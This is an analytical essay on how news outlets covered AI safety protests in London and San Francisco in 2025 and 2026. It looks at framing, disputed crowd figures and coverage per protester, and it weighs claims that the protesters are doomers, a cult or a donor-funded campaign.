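Transformer and Evans seem to describe the same lecturer. Transformer names her as Rachael Kent of King's College London, mentions that she won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, and says she spoke about corporate power. Evans mentions "a senior lecturer in digital economy" who talked about attention spans and was so boring that everyone started chatting. Both descriptions may be accurate, but Evans's doesn't explain why the organisers would have invited her.

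Evans's column relies almost entirely on the carnival and romper room frames. Marchers who boo fossil fuels and nuclear power remind him of cavemen "howling at an eclipse". Extinction comes up in a rhyming chant and in the last line, where he says that most of the marchers "can't wait to die". His one counterargument is that experts in the 1970s wrongly predicted that the silicon chip would leave almost everyone in Britain idle by 1999. This is a fair point about jobs, but it doesn't address whether people could control a system more capable than themselves.

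In other ways the column does not fit the paradigm well. Evans quotes no police or disapproving bystanders, and he is ruder about the companies' security guards than about the marchers. He was not in a hurry either, since the column appeared in an issue dated seven weeks after the march. Gruber found that British articles published longer after a protest began were more likely to include supportive frames, but Evans was writing a comic column and chose to mock.

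Transformer's article has plenty of colourful detail too. A cyclist plays Daft Punk at the back of the march, and diners in a burger restaurant stop eating to stare. An illustrator has spent six hours making a flag that reads "AI is the thief of everything". Here, though, the illustrator also explains the flag, saying that AI companies are scraping artists' work and replacing the artists.

Even so, Transformer leaves out the demand in PauseAI's press release, which asked company heads for a public statement. The long, sympathetic article explains only what each group wants in general. Its readers mostly follow AI policy and could perhaps guess the demand, but anyone else could finish the article without learning that the marchers were asking for much less than shutting down a laboratory.

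Neither writer includes a reply from OpenAI, Meta or Google. McLeod advises reporters to ask the target of a protest for a response, because doing so treats the protesters' charges as serious. But Lee found that Hong Kong articles with a response from the target mentioned disruption more often, quoted more criticism from outsiders and gave protesters a smaller share of the quotes. The share was smaller partly because quoting the target adds another voice. The companies' absence may have helped the London marchers by leaving them more of the article.

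### What was the march about?

The marchers disagreed about the protest's focus. One who was worried about extinction wrote in *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* that the day had mostly been about "Billionaire Tech CEOs Bad", despite its stated purpose. This marcher planned to judge the event partly by whether journalists covered it as a protest about extinction, and had so far found MIT Technology Review's report "mixed".

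Another marcher, sayyesdono, made the opposite complaint in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, objecting to the speakers' "Doomer anti AGI rhetoric". "Doomer" is a usually dismissive label for people who think AI may well cause human extinction. The marcher saw such talk as a form of hype because it made the technology sound so powerful. The volunteer who wrote Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) thought that the placards "weren't anti-technology" and that the marchers wanted a pause.

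Three people on the march described it very differently, so a reporter who found it confusing was not necessarily biased. Still, this kind of coverage fits a frame that Jules Boykoff identified in reports of the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle. He called it the "Amalgam of Grievances" frame, which presents protesters as wanting so many things that they seem to have no clear message.

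The London march of 5 December 2026 invited the same treatment. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* adds strained public services and harm to marginalised groups to the group's already long list of concerns before it reaches the actual request, which is for greater democratic oversight and regulation. Three reporters each picked out something different:

- Mills starts with "giant satirical heads" of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, moves straight on to demands for state controls, and then stresses the energy that data centres use.
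- Murden, in Socialist Worker, has the giant puppets in the second sentence, as a sign of opposition to AI's dominance over ordinary people's lives.
- Kumar (2026), in *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం*, a Telugu-language report from India, begins with the fear of losing jobs and reaches the giant figures in the second paragraph.

All three reports mention the heads, but each gives a different main grievance. The heads conveyed much more of the marchers' message than a robot costume would have. Onlookers who see a huge caricature of a technology billionaire at the front of a march can tell that the marchers object to that person's power, which was Pull the Plug's central complaint.

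Mills also reports that the police had made no arrests by mid-afternoon. Reporters seem to check for trouble even when there is none. On the day of the 2006 immigration marches in Los Angeles, some reporters were so surprised by the light traffic that they wrote stories about it.

### Reports that lead with the demand

KQED's report on the October 2026 rally at OpenAI gives the protesters' demand in the headline, the summary and the first sentence. They wanted a freeze on AI development so that the public and Congress could set limits. The report describes the crowd of about two dozen and their placards after that. One placard read "Water For People, Not Data Centers", so this protest, like the London ones, mixed several concerns. But the organisers had set a single demand for all 50 cities in the walkout, and the reporter used it. The reporter may also have focused on the demand because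 so small a crowd offered little else to describe.

IBTimes UK likewise began its report on the September 2026 protest at Downing Street with the call for tougher controls and researchers' warnings of catastrophe. Below the headline, it noted that experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and when it might happen. The picture at the top was a stock photograph from Unsplash, so readers saw no costumes.

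These reports are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the protest paradigm, in which reporters portray protests as carnivals or riots by default. They fit better with Lee's approach, which treats the paradigm as varying with the tactics, the newspaper and the time. The feature of the paradigm that best matches these reports is the omission or shortening of the protesters' demands, which occurs in friendly articles as well as hostile ones.

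### Is colour a bad thing?

Colourful detail alone is weak evidence that a report is hostile. Gruber cites Frank Dardis, who studied coverage of protests against the Iraq War and counted the devices that researchers associate with belittling coverage. Negative stories averaged 3.33 of these devices, but positive stories still averaged 2.02. Gruber also cites a 2017 study of the Indignados, who protested in Spain in 2011. Most of the coverage presented their protests as spectacle, but the tone was positive and the festive scenes made the movement look appealing.

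Drama also gets protesters into the news. McLeod recalls that the media largely ignored a campaign against pornography in Minneapolis until demonstrators ransacked an adult bookshop. A giant papier-mâché head can attract cameras without any damage, and a reporter who left it out would omit something the organisers wanted people to see. Personal details can also hold readers who would never choose to read about frontier models. For example, a story about why an illustrator spent six hours on a flag can introduce them to the dispute over copyright.

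Costumes, chants and personal stories become a problem when a report doesn't explain the reasons behind the protest. Kilgo advises reporters who use a word for an emotion, such as "angry", to explain what is behind it. The same rule would work for costumes. Unexplained props are easy to use against the people carrying them, as in Eastman's *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (2026). Sympathetic coverage can also leave out the explanation. The Los Angeles Times humanized the immigration marchers in 2006, but McLeod found no article that explained the issues in enough detail for readers to form a view on policy.

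A coalition could try to solve the problem by agreeing on a single demand, as Stop the AI Race did for its San Francisco march of 11 July 2026. This worked on at least one marcher, the novelist Robin Sloan. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) admired the "elegance" of demanding only a conditional pause, and would have stayed away from a march against AI in general.

Mission Local covered the same march in photographs. In *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*, Hunter (2026) introduces them with two sentences explaining that the marchers opposed a race to build the most powerful AI systems and naming the offices they visited. Neither sentence mentions police, disruption, or the condition that had persuaded Sloan to come.

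## How much coverage do the protests get for their size?

The "hundreds" in Hunter's headline could mean 200 people or 900. Reporters have used the same word for several of the larger AI marches, which makes it hard to judge whether the protests get more press than other crowds of their size. Some organisers and reporters have given more exact figures, but these often differ.

### The figures

The earliest protests were very small. According to Foot, two people attended PauseAI's first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023: Joseph Miller, now the branch's director, and Alistair Stewart. In May 2023, a reporter for MIT Technology Review saw "two or three people" heckling the audience outside a London talk by Sam Altman. The reporter recalled them in an article on the February 2026 march, and the blog Infotechzy (2026) reposted the article.

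The sizes of recent crowds are less certain. *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS, puts PauseAI's march of 21 November 2026 at nearly 1,000 people. Mills gives a similar figure, and neither report explains who did the counting. *Londra, protesta contro l'IA* (2026), from the Italian news agency LaPresse, gives only "hundreds" for the march on 5 December.

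The table compares organisers' and reporters' figures for ten protests. A dash marks a missing figure, and the last column lists only some of the outlets and writers that covered each protest.

| Protest | Organisers' figure | Reporters' figure | Covered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, London, Google DeepMind | 2 | – | Foot, three years later |
| May 2023, London, Altman's talk | – | Two or three | MIT Technology Review, in 2026 |
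| Summer 2025, London, PauseAI | – | A few dozen | Transformer, in 2026 |
| 28 February 2026, London | More than 300 (PauseAI); 500 over the day (Pull the Plug) | "A couple of hundred" (MIT Technology Review); about 300 at peak (Transformer) | Also The Independent, The Wall Street Journal, The Spectator |
| 21 March 2026, San Francisco | – | Nearly 200 | Futurism, Firstpost |
| 11 July 2026, San Francisco | – | Hundreds | Mission Local |
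| 17 September 2026, San Francisco, Dreamforce | – | About two dozen | The television station KTVU |
| 20 October 2026, San Francisco, OpenAI | – | About two dozen | KQED |
| 21 November 2026, London | – | Hundreds (Anadolu); nearly 1,000 (CiudadCCS) | Also Mills |
| 5 December 2026, London | – | Hundreds | LaPresse, Murden, Mills |

Organisers have often described their protests as record-breaking. *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, a notice for 21 October 2023, announced protests at seven locations in six countries. PauseAI called the February 2026 march the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI. Three weeks later, Michaël Trazzi called the San Francisco march the biggest AI safety protest in American history. These claims may well be true, but the earlier records were easy to beat. The previous London protest drew a few dozen people, so a march of 300 can be a world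 record, and a record makes a better headline than a turnout of 300.

The protests grew, but less steadily than PauseAI suggested. Miller said in the February press release that "every protest we hold is bigger than the last," but he later acknowledged in the comments on *One year of PauseAI UK* that the February 2025 protest had been smaller, because he was busy and had put less work into it. The post estimates that attendance doubles about every seven months, though Miller warned readers not to take that figure too seriously. At that rate, the 300 marchers of February 2026 would have become about 700 by late November, so a crowd of nearly 1,000 would be ahead of the trend.

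### How many people marched in February?

Attendance estimates vary most for the London march of 28 February 2026, from a couple of hundred people to "thousands". Much of the difference comes from what each person was counting.

Miller explained that PauseAI's figures tend to be the largest number of people present at any one time. A total for the day also includes people who left before the peak or arrived after it. Transformer reported an estimated 300 people at the peak, and attributed the figure of 500 to Pull the Plug, which counted the whole day, including the assembly after the march. Both figures could be right if, for example, 300 people were marching at the busiest moment, another 100 marched only at other times, and 100 more came only for the assembly. In that case, 400 people would have marched at some point and 500 would have attended over the day.

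Intelligibberish's *Anti-AI Protest Movement Grows* (2026), an article on a small website, reports "up to 500 protesters" marching through King's Cross, a figure that may include people who attended only the assembly. The headline omits "up to" and reads "500 March".

The peak crowd size was uncertain. The press release gave "more than 300" marchers, and Miller's later post gave "around 300". When a commenter questioned the figures, Miller called the number "highly uncertain" because the crowd had become too big for anyone to see all of it at once. He still thought it was reasonably conservative compared with Pull the Plug's figure of 500. CiudadCCS, which mentions the February march as background, gives "more than 300" as fact, without attributing it to the organisers.

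Extinction Rebellion UK's media volunteer remembered marching with "thousands", which is much harder to explain. Even 2,000 people would be four times Pull the Plug's total for the whole day. The volunteer was inside the crowd and writing for a group that supported the march, so this estimate deserves the least weight.

It is also hard to decide which marchers to count as AI safety protesters. Miller thought 150 was "a bit of an underestimate" for the number of PauseAI protesters in February, since many people had come for both groups. The December march drew people with an even wider range of concerns. The only exact number in Murden's report is for the 35 people who came by coach from north Devon, where they are fighting plans for a data centre near Great Torrington. They belong in the turnout, but using the full turnout to measure support for pausing frontier AI would mean counting people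 who had come about water and planning permission.

### Do AI protests get outsized coverage?

People who think AI protests get outsized coverage can point to the February march. At least five outlets covered it, including MIT Technology Review, The Independent and The Wall Street Journal, which Miller lists, as well as Transformer and The Spectator. That is about 1.7 outlets per hundred protesters for a crowd of 300, 1 for Pull the Plug's total of 500, and 2.5 for a crowd of 200.

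By comparison, a march for Palestinians in London on 10 October 2026 drew more than 250,000 people, according to *More Than 250,000 March in London in Solidarity With Palestinians* (Keenan, 2026), a report for the Palestine News Network. To match the AI march's 1.7 outlets per hundred protesters, it would have needed coverage from more than 4,000 outlets. If 200 outlets covered it (an illustrative guess), the figure would be 0.08, about a twentieth of the AI march's. Even if the crowd was only 100,000, the AI march would still have had about eight times as much coverage per person.

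By this measure, the claim is correct, but the measure favours almost any small protest that gets into the news at all. A newspaper that runs one report on 300 marchers doesn't run a thousand on 300,000, and the number of newspapers is limited. The three hunger strikers of September 2025 also got into at least five outlets, or 167 per hundred protesters. That is a hundred times the rate for the February marchers, but it doesn't show that editors found the hunger strikers a hundred times as newsworthy.

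Counting outlets also hides how much each one published. A newspaper that covers a huge march with a front-page story, a live blog and several opinion columns counts the same as one that gives it a single sentence. Some outlets also reuse one another's work, as they did with the hunger strikes. Haberler's *Londra'da yüzlerce eylemci yapay zeka düzenlemesi için Downing Sokağı'na yürüdü* (2026), a report of the November march on a Turkish news site, appears to be agency copy.

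A fairer test would compare AI marches with protests of similar size for other causes. One possible match is a Stop the War coalition protest against military spending, which drew several hundred people in London at about the time of PauseAI's November march, according to the Russian news site Life.ru. Xinhua, China's state news agency, also covered a protest on this subject in *London protesters condemn military spending, call for investment in education* (2026), a video with a one-sentence caption. Life.ru receives money from a Russian ministry, and the Russian and Chinese governments both have an interest in publicising British opposition to military spending. So even protests of the same size, in the same city and week, can get coverage for reasons unrelated to their size.

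A proper test would pair dozens of AI marches with other marches of similar size and search the same outlets for each. Without that test, it is fair to say that some AI marches got a lot of coverage per person, but not that they got more than other marches of a few hundred people.

### The protests that reporters missed

The February march is also a poor test of the claim because of selection bias, since it is well known partly because it was covered. To find out how often AI protests get covered, a researcher has to start from a list of protests made for another purpose and then look for the coverage.

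Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* contains something close to such a list. Its author, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, is a communication researcher and a critic of the movement. She took most of the dates from Stop AI's own events page and noted or linked to coverage of some of the protests. These are the demonstrations she lists for 2025, leaving out the subpoena served on Altman in November:

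| Date in 2025 | Target | Coverage she mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | OpenAI | None |
| 22 February | OpenAI | Local television; the student newspaper Golden Gate Xpress |
| 2 March | The driverless taxi company Waymo | None |
| 18 April | OpenAI | None |
| 23 May | OpenAI | One link |
| 25 July | OpenAI | None |
| 24 October | OpenAI | None |

Only two of the seven Stop AI demonstrations have any coverage listed. Those two have three pieces between them, an average of 1.5 per protest, but the average across all seven is about 0.4. Someone who knew only about the two covered protests might think reporters reliably turn up for the group, while the full list suggests they usually stayed away.

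The list has its own weaknesses. Weiss-Blatt was writing about how activists become radicalised and wasn't trying to find every article, so a protest without a link may still have been covered. An entry on an events page also doesn't prove that the protest went ahead. She gives no turnout figures, so we can't calculate coverage per person. Still, the list shows that protesting outside OpenAI did not guarantee Stop AI press coverage.

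Other protests may be missing from the press record in the same way. Ecosocialists Vancouver's *No AI Vancouver march tomorrow and more before(see below)* advertised a march on 3 October 2026, which it called the International Day of Protest Against AI, with speeches by candidates for city office. The notice for October 2023 covered seven locations. Both notices are useful starting points for a search, but neither can show how many people came.

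In *Images of Protest* (1996), the sociologists John McCarthy, Clark McPhail and Jackie Smith used this approach on a much larger scale. They compared police records of demonstrations in Washington, D.C., in 1982 and 1991 with coverage in The New York Times and The Washington Post and on three national television networks. The great majority got no coverage in any of these outlets. The best predictors of coverage were a demonstration's size and whether its subject was already getting a lot of news attention.

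The Washington study found that small demonstrations usually went unreported, so by that standard an AI protest march of 300 people that got into The Wall Street Journal did unusually well. But the study also found that a prominent subject improves a protest's chances of coverage, and AI was one of the biggest subjects in the news in 2026. The comparison is loose, because the study covered national outlets in a capital city decades ago, while many reports on the AI protests came from local or specialist outlets.

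### Why do reporters come?

A protest outside the offices of OpenAI, Google or Meta gives a reporter a household name to put in the headline. Many technology journalists also work in San Francisco and London, where most of the protests on record took place. But Stop AI had both advantages throughout 2025 and seems to have got little coverage. Its February protest stood out for the three arrests and for the chains on OpenAI's front doors, which police removed with bolt cutters. Disruption doesn't fully explain which protests got covered, however, since Weiss-Blatt also links to coverage of the May protest and mentions no arrests there.

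One interested reporter nearby can still determine whether a protest gets covered. Behlül Çetinkaya wrote Anadolu's reports on both the November 2026 march and the lone Pull the Plug activist who interrupted a London event in September, and the agency might otherwise have missed them.

Novelty probably helped the protests get coverage in early 2026. MIT Technology Review's story was partly about how the movement had grown since 2023, when it was two or three hecklers, and could now "rally significant crowds". Miller also thinks the media find many PauseAI members more interesting than seasoned activists because they have never campaigned before. But novelty should wear off, and outlets in several countries were still covering the London marches at the end of the year.

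The growing interest in AI fits the evidence better. In 2025, most of Stop AI's protests outside OpenAI got little press coverage. In October 2026, about two dozen people rallied outside the same company, and KQED ran a full report. KTVU had covered a protest of similar size at Dreamforce in September, two days after the Downing Street protest and during a wave of stories about extinction. The October rally was also part of the national walkout, so a local reporter could cover it as part of a national story.

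Public interest is hard to separate from turnout, because the same alarming news can draw both reporters and protesters. Organisers' effort is also hard to separate from turnout. Miller found that attendance always rose with the work he put into a protest, and an organiser with more time to recruit marchers presumably also has more time to call journalists.

Marchers and editors may not be responding to the same news. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon dominated AI headlines in the week of the February march, and Transformer's reporter expected to hear about it in every conversation, but the marchers the reporter asked had not been following it.

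## Who calls the protesters doomers or a cult, and does the evidence bear it out?

The harshest descriptions of the protesters come mostly from people writing about the AI safety movement as a whole rather than reporters covering marches. These critics include a communication researcher, conservative bloggers, technology investors and political groups that AI companies back. They have called the protesters a doomsday cult, a front for rich donors and a crowd of Luddites. Other critics, who distrust the AI companies, say that anyone warning about AGI is repeating the companies' advertising.

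Nearly all these attacks use the word "doomer". The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt tried to define it in the spring of 2023 in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*. By her definition, a doomer makes up scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity, has no evidence for them, has consumed too much science fiction, wants AI stopped, thinks only a chosen few can stop it, and asks frightened people for money. The policy analyst Adam Thierer added that doomers ignore trade-offs. A person has to meet all seven criteria, so a marcher who wants a treaty but claims no special role and raises no money would not count. The definition also assumes that the scenarios are baseless, which is the main point the two sides dispute.

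Super PACs, American political committees that can spend unlimited sums, use the word more loosely, as a label for the whole AI safety community, according to *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, an April 2026 Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Their backers include Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump. The article also states that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to all of humanity, though it cites no survey.

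### Are they a doomsday cult?

Weiss-Blatt compared the movement to "other doomsday cults" in 2024. She returned to the argument in Techdirt after Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, disappeared in November 2025. She starts from the group's slogans, such as "AI Will Kill Us All" and "Close OpenAI or We're All Gonna Die!" People who believe this literally, she argues, live under a strain that makes it harder to cope with anything else. They also stop caring about ordinary consequences. Kirchner said in 2024 that the founders didn't really care about their criminal records, because everyone might be dead soon. If the belief makes every sacrifice look small, a member can do something extreme without being ordered to, and Weiss-Blatt thinks this can end in violence.

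The reasoning about sacrifice is sound, but it would apply equally to people facing a real emergency, so it isn't evidence that the belief is deluded. The evidence of strain is limited to Kirchner and Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer who told Huck that she cries a few times a week. Two people are too few to tell how common such distress is among the protesters, or whether climate activists have less of it.

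Researchers who study cults look mainly at how a group treats its members, not at what it predicts about the future. They have no single definition of a cult, and *Understanding Cult Membership*, an article on a San Diego State University site about Jonestown, points out that mainstream groups share some of the usual marks. It cites Marc Galanter, who describes a cult as having shared beliefs, cohesion, rules of behaviour and a charismatic leader.

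The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton used a stricter definition of a cult, with three criteria: a charismatic leader whom members come to worship, "thought reform" (systematic pressure that breaks down independent judgement), and leaders who exploit members for money or sex. He also listed eight signs of thought reform. *How Cults Manipulate a Person’s Thinking and Behavior* explains that political movements can also show these signs, and that the more signs a group shows, the more restrictive it is.

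| Lifton's mark | PauseAI | Stop AI |
|---|---|---|
| Worshipped leader | Founder has handed over to Maxime Fournes | Members elected a new leader, then expelled Kirchner |
| Thought reform | Open meetings; tight control of public messaging | Apocalyptic slogans and abuse of outsiders; open quarrels over messaging |
| Exploitation of members | None reported | None reported; members kept Kirchner from the group's money |

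PauseAI's published rules are mostly the reverse of what Lifton described. Anyone can join its meetings, and members should be open to being wrong about how to prevent AI risks, though the page with this rule doesn't invite them to doubt the risks themselves. A separate code asks members to criticise ideas, not people, and gives them an address for complaints. PauseAI's protest code bans violence and lawbreaking and asks for "action over doom". Volunteers for the American organisation must sign a pledge of nonviolence, according to a statement in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*.

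The group's control over what people say is its closest match to Lifton's list. Holly Elmore told Goldman that PauseAI vets volunteers and tightly controls its messaging, and under the protest code, marchers are supposed to avoid statements that could damage the movement's reputation. Lifton's "milieu control" is much broader, covering all communication within a group's world and often involving isolation from everyone else. PauseAI's rules are more like a political party's. According to the values page, members must be "extra careful to not look crazy" because people often dismiss their concerns as crazy. The control hasn't produced much unity either. In 2026 the international group publicly broke with Elmore's, as described in *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*.

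Stop AI looked worse under its founders. Its Twitter account called the head of the organisation behind the forum LessWrong a "pro-extinction murderer". Guido Reichstadter wrote in September 2024 that if people treated AGI developers with precaution proportional to the danger, many of them "would have a bullet put through their head". This is uncomfortably close to Lifton's gravest sign of a cult, the belief that outsiders have lost the right to exist.

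But the group did not obey its founders, whereas the leader of a cult of the kind Lifton described would have kept control of the money and the members. On 28 October 2025, members elected Matthew Hall, known as Yakko, as leader. Hall wanted a more hopeful message than Kirchner's, and Futurism traces the final break to a disagreement over messaging for a protest. Kirchner then allegedly assaulted Hall in a dispute over the group's funds. The members refused to give Kirchner the money, went to the police, warned the AI companies and expelled him. By April 2026, the group had five co-leaders.

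The wider movement is also too divided to be one cult. Donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, fund much AI safety research. Yet Emile Torres, a philosopher who has called effective altruism "sort of a cult", is among Stop AI's best-known supporters, Transformer reports. In February 2025, a Stop AI protester jumped on stage at an effective altruism conference and called the speaker a murderer.

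"Doomsday" is the more accurate half of the phrase, and it fits PauseAI too. In the summer of 2026 the group's leader wrote in PauseAI's *Into the endgame* that "the point of no return towards loss of control is approaching". Deciding whether that is a delusion requires evidence about AI, not just about the group. Weiss-Blatt warns readers in a footnote not to confuse Stop AI with PauseAI, although she later told Goldman that the views of both could radicalise people.

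### Did donors manufacture the panic?

Four days after the Dreamforce rally of September 2026, Eastman called it "manufactured AI panic" on the conservative site Legal Insurrection. Eastman opens the article by comparing the marchers' warnings to earlier "mass hysteria events" and arguing that their "carefully curated message and custom t-shirts" don't look like the work of a grassroots movement. HotAir, another conservative site, reprinted this opening.

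T-shirts are poor evidence of rich backers. According to the New York Post report that Eastman quotes, a few dozen people marched at a conference with more than 40,000 attendees. Assuming $20 a shirt, shirts for 36 people would cost $720, which the marchers could have paid themselves. The small turnout doesn't suggest a well-funded movement either. Eastman also says the march was on a Friday, but the report says Thursday.

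Better-informed critics point to the funding. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar and now founder of an AI super PAC, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. The investor Garry Tan writes of an ideology "backed by billions," which he blames in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail* for the attack on Sam Altman's home.

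The best piece of evidence comes from Weiss-Blatt's (2026) documentary review, *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*. The Future of Life Institute gave $500,000 to the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit critical of technology companies, for policy work and "messaging cohesion" among people worried about existential risk. So at least one large donor has paid to coordinate what the movement says. The institute, PauseAI's largest funder, has also paid for online videos about AI risk.

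But very little of this money seems to reach the protesters. PauseAI puts its total budget from 2023 to mid-2026, excluding the separate American organisation, at under $600,000. That is less than 0.3% of $200 million, the lowest amount "hundreds of millions" can mean. Weiss-Blatt herself writes in Techdirt that Stop AI, unlike others in the field, is not a funded organisation. It had four full-time members and about 15 part-time volunteers, and when someone asked about its finances, the group replied on Twitter that it was poor.

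PauseAI UK is more open to suspicion because it takes large gifts from donors it does not name publicly. Its director, Joseph Miller, concedes that an outsider might suspect it of being a front for an AI investor or a foreign government. Its board checks these donors, and anyone giving more than £10,000 must explain where the money came from and declare major financial interests in AI. Outsiders still have to trust the board's checks, because the board consists of Miller and three other long-standing members.

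The super PACs also accuse safety campaigners of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. Two of the movement's biggest donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in the company. The Future of Life Institute says that it takes no money from Big Tech or from companies trying to build AGI, and that its largest donor by far, Vitalik Buterin, has no role in its decisions. It makes an exception for Tallinn, who sits on its board and influences its positions. His role is a real conflict of interest, but its connection to PauseAI is indirect.

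Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, worries that many people in AI safety are "too cozy with AI companies" to propose anything that would hurt them. This is a fair criticism of some researchers and lobbyists, but a strange one to make of protesters who are demanding a halt. They have marched to Anthropic's office repeatedly, and two men have gone on hunger strike outside it. The accusers also have their own interests, since Meta and OpenAI stand to lose money if the protesters succeed.

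An astroturf campaign is one that only pretends to come from ordinary people. Proof that someone had hired the marchers would support calling the protests astroturf. A grant to the organisers is weaker evidence, because charities and trade unions pay organisers too.

### Do donors pay for the coverage too?

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit launched in 2022, pays the salaries of early-career reporters at outlets such as NBC News, Bloomberg and The Verge, and gives grants for single articles. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists the Future of Life Institute among its funders, along with Moskovitz's foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder, offered to match up to $200,000 in donations to the center.

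The arrangement caused trouble in late 2025, when a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against non-profits that criticised it. One of the non-profits in the story was the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, as Tani (2025) revealed in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* for the news site Semafor, and NBC then added a disclosure. OpenAI's complaint was fair, because readers should have learned of the connection from the start, but it did not show that the story was wrong.

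The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows. There were 16 fellows that year, up from seven the year before. Safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics, and none of the topics listed is a protest. The review doesn't compare the fellows with other reporters on the same beat, who may write about deepfakes and chatbots just as often.

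The Dossier, a newsletter, makes the charge more cleverly in *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*. It accepts that Tarbell's staff never see a funded article before publication, but argues that they don't need to in order to influence coverage. A panel chooses which proposals get money, Tarbell's staff decide when the panel disagrees, and the average grant is more than $7,600 per article. Choosing what gets written is a form of editorial power, like an editor's choice of which protests to cover. But to show a slant, The Dossier would have to compare the proposals Tarbell accepted with those it turned down.

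The figure soon changed as it spread. *The Data Center Fear Factory and the Money That Quietly Runs It*, by amuse on X, credits The Dossier and gives the average correctly in the text. But its subheading, which has "Anti-Data Center Journalists" making "$7,600-$20,000 an Article", turns the average into a minimum and describes reporters on AI as opponents of data centres.

Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, told Tani that a "strict firewall" separates its funding from the fellows' work, and that fellows and newsrooms have total autonomy. Tani found that some of the fellows' articles were positive about AI and others criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic. He still thought editors should hesitate before taking in reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. Semafor itself had briefly hosted a fellow and published none of the fellow's work.

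The Verge, which covered the 2025 hunger strikes, and MIT Technology Review, which covered the February 2026 march, have both hosted Tarbell fellows, but that proves little unless a fellow wrote or edited the reports. Transformer has a clearer connection, because Tarbell publishes it. In its November 2025 guide to the protest groups, Transformer discloses that it receives money from the Future of Life Institute. It also discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, right after describing ControlAI's criticism of that foundation. The guide includes a detail that a publicist for PauseAI would have left out, which is that PauseAI had organised a protest the year before with the man then accused of threatening OpenAI's staff.

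### Luddites, "anti-AI" and the headlines

People who use "Luddite" as an insult generally mean someone who hates machines. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that the original Luddites, English textile workers of the 19th century, "were not against technology". They opposed its unchecked introduction, which was disrupting their lives. By that account, the comparison isn't much of an insult. It fits the illustrators who marched in London over stolen artwork, but applies less to marchers who fear extinction.

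The label "anti-AI" fits Stop AI best. The group proposed permanently banning neural networks above a fixed amount of computing power, with life in prison for violations, though it has since deleted the proposal. Weiss-Blatt notes in Techdirt that tens of existing models already exceeded the limit. The proposal would have allowed smaller systems, but "anti-AI" is acceptable shorthand for it.

"Anti-AI" is a bad description of PauseAI, whose values include "Using AI is ok". The group uses AI models to translate its website and says it doesn't want "purity spirals", in which members compete to be the strictest. When Transformer published its guide, PauseAI supporters complained about the label in the comments. One wrote that the group was "anti-AGI", which was "COMPLETELY different". On 28 November 2025, Transformer amended the guide to clarify that not all the groups oppose every form of AI,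 and its title now refers to "the groups protesting over AI". Fortune still used the label in April 2026, when its headline on Goldman's article called PauseAI and Stop AI "the anti-AI groups".

Other headlines use "doomer," as in Palladium magazine's essay *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) and The Atlantic's *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025). SFGATE used a neutral term, "tech activist," in its headline about the search for Kirchner, *Bay Area tech activist's dramatic disappearance leads to grueling search* (Briefly).

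| Source | Type | Label in the headline | Who or what it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* | Magazine article | "AI Doomers" | People who fear an AI catastrophe |
| Landau-Taylor | Magazine essay | "Artificial Intelligence Doomers" | The coalition trying to slow AI |
| The Dossier | Opinion | "Doomer Dispatch" | Articles that Tarbell funds |
| Tan | Opinion | "AI Doomerism" | The beliefs Tan blames for an attack |
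| Techdirt | Opinion | "Anti-AI Activist", "Doomer Rhetoric" | Kirchner and his movement's language |
| Goldman | News | "Anti-AI groups" | PauseAI and Stop AI |
| Wilkins, day three | News | "Anti-AI Activist" | Reichstadter |
| Briefly, from SFGATE | News | "Tech activist" | Kirchner |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | News | "Growing movement" | AI safety advocates |

In these nine headlines, which are not a representative sample, the news reports avoid "doomer". Essayists and opponents use it, mostly about a set of beliefs and only once in connection with a particular protester. "Anti-AI" sounds more polite but can mislead readers more, because it misrepresents what PauseAI wants. Readers can at least infer from "doomer", though it is rude, what the protesters fear.

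### Do the protesters repeat the companies' hype?

When Wilkins reported on the third day of Reichstadter's fast, he cited scholars who regard talk of a race to AGI as a calculated campaign by companies. The journalist Brian Merchant made a similar argument in a 2023 Los Angeles Times article, which Weiss-Blatt quotes in Techdirt. He wrote that OpenAI gains when people believe its product could "remake – or unmake – the world", because that frightening power is what it is selling. If so, protesters who warn of extinction are also advertising the product for free.

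Landau-Taylor argues that the people trying to slow AI have so far only accelerated it, and the movement's history gives this some support. Moskovitz and Tallinn's early investments in Anthropic helped start one of the companies that the protesters now want to stop.

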